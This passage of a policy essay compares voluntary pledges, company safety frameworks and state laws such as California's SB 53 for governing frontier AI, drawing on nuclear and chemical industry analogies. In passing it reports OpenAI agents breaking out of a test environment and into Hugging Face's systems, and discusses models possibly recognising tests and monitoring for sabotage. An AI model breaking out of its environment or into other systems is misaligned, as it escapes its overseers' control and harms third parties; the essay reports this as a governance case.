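Each company earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. If both are unsafe, they get 38.5 each, instead of the 51 each they would get if both were safe. This conflict arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, companies choose safety on their own. Below it, both companies do better on average by taking the risk, so safety rules are wasteful in the model.

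Han and colleagues then let companies make binding pledges and simulated 100 players who tend to copy successful strategies. Some players pledge and keep their word, and some of these also punish cheats. Others pledge and cheat, openly take risks without pledging, or stay safe without pledging. Either the other player or an outside institution can punish an offender by slowing it down, but a player who punishes also loses some speed.

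Pledges did better than blanket punishment for two reasons. When the risk was low, strong blanket punishment made companies take precautions that left everyone worse off, while the pledge system let them openly decline and carry on. When the risk was moderate and punishment was fairly weak, a lot of unsafe behaviour remained under blanket punishment. Pledges reduced it because a company that had offered to pledge dropped its precautions if its rival refused. This lowered the rival's payoff from 76.2 to 38.5, which made pledging more attractive.

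That second mechanism is alarming outside the model because it disciplines reckless companies by making careful ones reckless too. This is tolerable only if a disaster hurts nobody else, and the model assumes that the risk-taker loses its own gains while bystanders lose nothing. With a 30% chance of disaster, having two unsafe companies is a better outcome in the model than having two safe ones. But the ranking would reverse if a disaster also did outsiders harm worth about a fifth of what the two safe companies would have earned together, and an AI catastrophe could do vastly more harm than that.

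The model also assumes that the race is short and that others can see when a company cheats. Han and colleagues report that an earlier version with more players gave similar results, but the range in which companies choose safety by themselves disappeared as the number of players grew. The model therefore gives decent support for enforcing promises, but it does not show that a company should be free to refuse precautions against mass death.

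A rule's effect also depends on which companies it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes another game, between the developer of a general-purpose model and the specialist firms that adapt it. In it, a weak safety requirement on the specialists alone can make the final products less safe than no requirement at all, because the developer spends less on safety when it knows the specialists must make up the difference. This supports placing duties on the few companies that build the models.

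### The nuclear industry's mutual inspections

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body through which power companies inspect each other. The Deepwater Horizon commission studied it closely as a possible model for oil drilling. By then INPO was inspecting each of 66 sites every two years. It sent teams of about 20 people, a third of them permanent staff and the rest on loan from other companies. They spent two weeks on site and graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5.

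INPO's president read out the grades to all 26 chief executives in a private room, and anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance. If a company ignored INPO, INPO could call its chief executive, then its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) notes that INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance. The industry runs this enforcement pyramid itself, backed by a government regulator.

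The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the regulator's role. INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, found serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job. After the company failed to fix them, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. In 1991 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found no evidence that the commission relied on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections.

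By INPO's figures, the typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and by 2007 most had none. Radiation doses and industrial accidents among staff fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels. Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused, because every plant joined and federal regulation continued during the same period. Reliable plants also sell more electricity, so improving safety often raised profits. INPO has had failures too, such as the badly degraded reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which it reported on in 2002. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has said some of INPO's inspections weren't rigorous enough and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

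### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. The industry's reputation collapsed after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 its American trade association launched Responsible Care, which committed every member to more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider checked the results. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

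King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers, and they then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they found no evidence that it helped.

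Dirty companies may have joined because they expected trouble cleaning up, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by using facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Their published results, which cover 1988 to 2001, are harsher: membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. One explanation is that a respectable label protected members from pressure to improve.

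The emissions data show little sign that Responsible Care succeeded, although the Deepwater Horizon commission viewed it more favorably, citing research that credited its success to pressure from fellow executives. INPO also had peer pressure, but it had inspectors who could see inside the plants and a regulator that could close them. King and Lenox quote a description of that regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

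Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, any of which could damage the reputation of the rest. But AI developers compete much more fiercely than the power companies did, and their technology changes faster. An inspector on loan from one laboratory could learn another's training methods. Permanent inspectors would avoid that problem if they were paid enough. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) uses its members' dues to match industry salaries. It would be harder to keep the largest companies from controlling the inspection body. INPO's board consists mainly of its members' chief executives. If a similar board ran AI inspections, and a new developer had to pass one to get insurance or chips, its competitors could keep it out of the market unless it could appeal to someone they did not control.

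## Company safety frameworks and voluntary pledges

Frontier AI developers still do most of their own checking, against rules that each company wrote for itself, whereas nuclear plants have outside inspectors. Those rules are usually in a safety framework, a written policy setting out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Many companies have also signed public pledges, often at a government's invitation. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A weakness in a company's policy can therefore end up in a statute.

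### How Anthropic's policy works

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and sets four capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new kinds. The third covers AI that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI.

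Anthropic has found the fourth threshold difficult to define. It will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It will also do so if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

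In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely stop progress from slowing. If the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without those tools but stayed at ninefold with them, AI would account for half the pace of progress, but the second trigger would not apply. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend will probably stay steady. This is a fair way to watch for runaway acceleration, but it allows a company to become very dependent on automated research before the strictest precautions are required.

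The policy no longer names the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, Anthropic has to argue its case in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

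Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in the company's models. The four findings supporting that claim are weaker, with two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several weak findings can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all share the same mistake. One possible mistake, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

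For each threshold, the policy separately sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks all frontier developers should do. For known chemical and biological weapons, the two are similar. Anthropic runs "classifiers", programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It also limits who may bypass them, pays outsiders to find ways around them and guards the model against theft.

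The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry is wider for automated research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Under the industry recommendations, developers would also need a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and controls to stop employees, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's rules on use. These controls would matter a great deal to anyone who fears that a company boss could seize power with AI, but they are among the recommendations that Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

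Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Both must explicitly approve any decision that relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. Anthropic must show the full report to at least 200 employees. It must commission an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

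What happens if the safeguards are not ready? Under the first version, as GovAI explains, Anthropic had to pause development. Under the present one, its firm promises depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clearly no rival will soon match it | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
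| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that strong argument | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race in which one company is careless, which is the situation most people worry about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table does not cover. It went further than the policy's wording suggests on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also plans a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes,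 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

### How OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks differ

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

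The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, a danger missing from Anthropic's four thresholds. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list of tracked capabilities five months earlier. In an earlier 2025 version of its framework, DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. So all three companies have, at some point, made some of their precautions conditional on what their competitors do.

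### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

The Biden White House secured the first big set of joint pledges. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments, including to have testers attack their models before release, share information about dangers, protect their models from theft, and publish what the models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes each commitment.

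The July version of the White House pledge applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could have avoided every commitment by staying just behind the leader. In September the White House changed it to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 went further. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written there, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42.

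On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The other signatures came from Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, are not on the list. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the accord calls for:

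- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

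Companies that signed the Seoul text had promised to stop at some level of risk, but none of the accord's four layers contains a stopping point. The layers concern how a company organises its checks, so a company could have all four and still release a model that its auditor thought dangerous.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the last layer is softer, as each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model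 safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might follow, and Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

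The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is looser still. The Next Web reported that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

### Whether companies keep their promises

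Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each question, they searched what the company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point if they found enough evidence. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the material that decided its score.

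The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 questions. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Companies scored by far the worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had together published evidence for only about half of the points available to them.

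A company can score zero in this study without having broken its word. Only one of the eight commitments required it to publish anything, and describing how it guards its weights could help thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect unreleased weights makes little sense for them. A company can also score too high, because it gets the point for publishing an impressive account of its practices whether or not the account is accurate. We also can't tell from such scores whether a company acted because of its promise, since one that was already testing its models in 2022 would score as well as one that started because it had signed.

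Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be precise, suit each company's role and be publicly verifiable. The 2026 accord does little for public verification, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. An outsider repeating the study in 2027 could perhaps confirm that each company had hired an auditor, but might never learn what the auditor found.

Anthropic now also publishes assessments of its own progress on safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September. The goal is much more precise than anything in the White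 House text, but Anthropic chose it, ran the comparison and judged the result, and it describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments".

### Why pledges weaken

Companies tend to weaken promises that become hard to keep. Wildeford cites one that predates the current AI race. In 2018, after staff protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical landscape.

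Anthropic's central promise lasted about two and a half years. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic ended that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to be more transparent and accountable. In the policy itself, the company explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field.

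Anthropic acknowledged that it withdrew the promise before any competitor had forced it to choose. That was more honest than keeping the promise on paper and breaking it later, but it meant nobody found out whether the promise would have held.

The worry behind the change is reasonable, since in the racing game Han and colleagues modelled, a careful company with a reckless rival earned almost nothing. A promise that binds only if others behave well avoids that position, but it may rarely bind. Anthropic's second promise in the table above requires strong evidence about all its relevant competitors. If there were four of them, and each independently had an 80% chance of providing such evidence, the condition would be met only 41% of the time. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether the condition had been met, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

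Conditional promises can also weaken one another. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second may relax its requirements, as its framework allows, and a third may then cite the first two to justify doing the same. The second and third developers would both still be following their policies.

Other changes are to the details of a policy. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it applied the standard to a model for the first time. The company argued, reasonably, that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that theft by a few skilled employees would add little. But when a company loosens a rule about a week before the rule takes effect, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change corrects a mistake or just suits the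 company. Some revisions have made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand outside reviews and to approve the reviewers.

### The case for letting companies change their rules

The companies' best defence is that their early rules were guesses. In 2023 Anthropic set a threshold at which models able to copy themselves and survive on their own would need stricter safeguards, but it later concluded that abilities at that level did not call for them. It also required a full round of tests every three months, then found that this took time its teams could have spent improving the tests. If a legislature had written those rules into law in 2023, companies might still be following them.

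Wildeford makes a broader version of this argument. Airlines followed voluntary safety practices before the American government turned them into regulations, and companies can show whether a rule is workable by trying it first. A practice that becomes common in an industry can also help a court decide whether a company was negligent. But he warns that aviation had decades to go through these stages, and that with AI there may be less time and less room for mistakes.

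Companies may also copy good practices from each other without any law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic asks recruits who chose it because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The claim is plausible, since these companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but Amodei runs Anthropic, which benefits if people believe it. This pressure also works only for practices that job applicants can see, and the weight-security scores suggest that much is hidden from them.

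Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite changed both how the company measures danger and what it does once it has found danger. The argument that early rules were guesses justifies the first change but gives much less support to the second. To justify giving up an unconditional pause, Anthropic had to rely on its other argument, that one company cannot safely stop alone. If that is right, it is a reason for rules that bind all the companies at once. Amodei seems to agree, since he now proposes legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed.

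### Who holds power under a pledge

Pledges appeal to people who fear the state because they bind only the companies that sign them, no official can use them to imprison anyone, and a company can leave if it thinks a pledge has become foolish. But they also leave decisions that affect everyone to a few executives. Anthropic, for example, must explain in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks. In most cases, two people at the company have the final say on that, and they don't have to convince anyone outside it.

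Under Rost's three-part test of accountability, outsiders must be able to see what the company does, some competent body must be able to make it explain itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Anthropic's reports go some way towards meeting the first condition. Its board and trust partly meet the second, although both are part of the company's own governance. As for consequences, customers and staff can leave, but no outside body can use the policy to stop a release.

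The September accord gives the government more influence than its lack of penalties suggests. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines, according to Stan. The companies need the government's goodwill for contracts and export permits, so they may find the task force's requests as hard to refuse or appeal against as those of the imaginary ministry that invited companies to show it their new models.

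Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision to its chief executive and scaling officer, but the company also says there that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

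## Laws that require companies to publish safety plans

California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but leaves most of the content to the company. Since 1 January 2026, the state's attorney general has been able to sue a developer that ignores its own framework. Before then, such a developer risked little more than embarrassment. New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws, and the European Union has a more demanding version.

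### How a promise becomes a legal duty

AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the protection of model weights, and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds, so a company may choose high or low ones, provided it writes them down and keeps to them.

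Each time a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and how much outsiders took part in them. Anyone can then compare the report with the framework. If they don't match, the attorney general can sue the company. The attorney general can also sue over misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

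A company can change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A change as large as the one Anthropic made in February 2026 is therefore lawful if the company explains it. Read literally, the rule lets a company loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day, and publish the change four weeks later.

Companies may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years. They also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. An earlier draft would have made those assessments public. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The confidential summaries cover an important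 part of the danger, since the OpenAI agents that broke out in July were in a test environment, not a product on sale.

### The three state laws compared

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the rewrite aligned it with California's law. Illinois passed its own law in July 2026, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force. The table draws on the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and a summary of the Illinois penalties by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

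| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies that must publish a framework** | Those with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| **What they must publish** | A framework, and a report with each new model | Same, but the framework must give its account "in detail" | Same as California, plus the findings of a yearly outside audit |
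| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| **Who receives confidential reports** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency |
| **Who enforces the publishing duties** | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

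Companies that pass the computing threshold but earn less than $500 million have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the fines in the California and New York statutes apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that ignores these duties faces no penalty under either.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it files a statement of its owners and contacts and pays a share of the new office's costs. An unregistered company owes $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, but the Act gives the office no power to refuse a company that has filed and paid. The office can decide what information the form must contain and write further reporting rules, so a hostile official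 could demand excessive paperwork, which would inconvenience a company of this size but not prevent it from developing or deploying a model.

### The European Union's stricter version

A company that faithfully follows a poor safety plan has probably obeyed California's law but may still be breaking the European Union's. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Officials can therefore judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, as well as whether it followed its plan.

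In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how to meet these duties. Under Article 55 of the Act, signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply, while other companies must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore makes enforcement more predictable but doesn't give a company immunity. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

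Companies that follow that chapter give the European AI Office their framework and a report on each model. They also publish summaries where this helps manage the risks. European officials therefore learn more than California's do, but the public may learn less than it does under California's law.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows much larger fines, of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. If releasing a model a month early is worth $440 million, as in the earlier estimate, a fine of that size would deter a company that thought it had more than about a 29% chance of being fined. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only on 2 August 2026, and a contested case would normally take longer than the four months from then to December. Models that were on the market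 before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing. SB 53 gives no Californian official that power. This power makes the European rules much better suited to stopping a dangerous release but also much easier to misuse, so it matters that the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel a fine.

### What happened in California's first year

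*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to carrying out SB 53, explains the law's reasoning. Companies understand their own models best, so the state trusts them to design precautions and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check the claims. The evidence should then help legislators write better laws. In the first year, journalists and a small non-profit did much of the checking that became public.

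The published frameworks vary widely in quality. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judges that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" document that describes its precautions in general terms, even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns about the dangers of superintelligence. California has no realistic way to make xAI provide the detail that its competitors do.

OpenAI promised more and drew more criticism. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. According to Fortune (2026), the company also conceded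 that its wording was "ambiguous".

The Midas Project made another, simpler complaint in September, about the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI had published in May to satisfy SB 53. In the framework, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing any of the tiers. It instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

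A tier is missing for each of four dangers in each of three releases, or twelve in all. The maximum fine would be $12 million if a court counted each missing tier as a violation, or $3 million if it counted one violation per release. New York's scale would allow $34 million for twelve violations. All of these fines are much smaller than $440 million. Only the attorney general can bring the case that would settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

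When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general investigated anyway and sued OpenAI in November. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom was wrong to veto the stricter SB 1047 and settle for a narrower law.

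### Why companies may write vague plans

Under a law that punishes broken promises, a company that commits to a named test before every release takes on more legal risk than one that commits to "appropriate" testing, because a precise promise is easier to break. SB 53 could therefore make the next generation of safety frameworks worse. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that companies grade their own work and also write the standards for it, which the group calls largely inadequate. The Midas Project exists to find violations, so it is not a neutral observer of the companies, but the statute itself clearly creates an incentive to write vague commitments.

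New York's requirement of detail partly remedies the problem, since its new office can write rules clarifying what the requirement means. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies very rigorously, for constitutional and practical reasons. A legislature could do more by writing a statute that requires each framework to name its tests and the result that would trigger each safeguard, without letting any official decide whether that result was strict enough. A court could then tell whether a company had kept its promise, and the state would gain very little discretion.

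Defenders of the present laws reply that legislators would get the details wrong. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Anthropic's 2023 rules, which it later discarded, support this argument. A stronger law may well have failed in 2025 anyway. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled companies' existing practices became law. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even SB 53, which Anthropic supported, and three other business groups wanted changes, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

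### Whether disclosure prevents harm

SB 53 allows a company to publish an honest report about a dangerous model and release the model on the same day. Outsiders may therefore have no time to object, and no official can use the law to delay the release. Governor Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

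That advocacy group's main complaint is that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and co-authors, by contrast, describe public bodies as having the power to verify what companies claim. The statute supports the advocacy group's view, since it gives officials summaries and a right to sue, but no right to enter a company or test a model. The attorney general can use general powers of investigation, as in the OpenAI case, but only after something has aroused suspicion. Illinois's audits should narrow this gap from 2028.

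The missing risk tiers are the best evidence that disclosure has an effect. Without a published framework, nobody outside OpenAI would have known that it had promised to assess each model for loss of control, so nobody would have noticed the omission. A legal duty may also help people inside a company. An engineer who wants another week of testing can tell an impatient executive that skipping it would be unlawful. This is plausible, but such conversations would be private, so we can't tell from the record so far how often they happen.

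These laws can't make a company careful if it is willing to be openly careless. That requires someone other than the company to set the standard.

### One federal law or several state laws

Companies object that every new state law adds to their costs. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". So far the differences are modest. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) finds that all three states use the same core template, and a company can write one framework for all of them. OpenAI's framework uses both the European term "systemic risk" and the American "critical safety incident". The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, and only Illinois requires an audit, but a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to track these differences.

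Conflicting definitions across thirty states would be a more serious problem. California and Illinois themselves accept the principle of uniform rules, since both stop their own cities from regulating frontier developers separately.

Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, according to CSIS, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened the federal funding of states whose laws his administration considers onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges. The federal government can also limit SB 53 through its contracts, because the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

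The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft of mid-2026, would have created federal disclosure duties much like California's in exchange for a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the three state frontier laws most, but was unsure whether it would cover others, such as a chatbot law that affects how a company trains its model. Bullock would accept replacing state disclosure laws one-for-one with federal ones, but thinks courts would apply the clause to other state laws too. By December 2026, none of the three leading federal proposals would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the publication Transformer.

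The main argument for a single federal regulator is competence. Bullock points out that the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing complicated rules and far more staff and money than any state agency. But a single regulator's failures affect the whole country. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, blamed the lack of federal legislation on politicians captive to special interests, Capitol News Illinois reported. Bullock adds that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Yet Lutnick's department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, without due process for the company. The same officials could neglect the published rules and still act arbitrarily outside them.

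If three regulators each had an independent 20% chance of falling under the industry's influence and ceasing to enforce the law, the chance that all three would do so is 0.8%. The real figure would be higher, because the same companies lobby in every capital and the states hire from the same small group of experts. Since working on the Carnegie guide, one contributor has joined the Californian office that receives companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Extra regulators also don't fix faults in the law's wording. New York copied California's definitions, including the incident threshold that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet.

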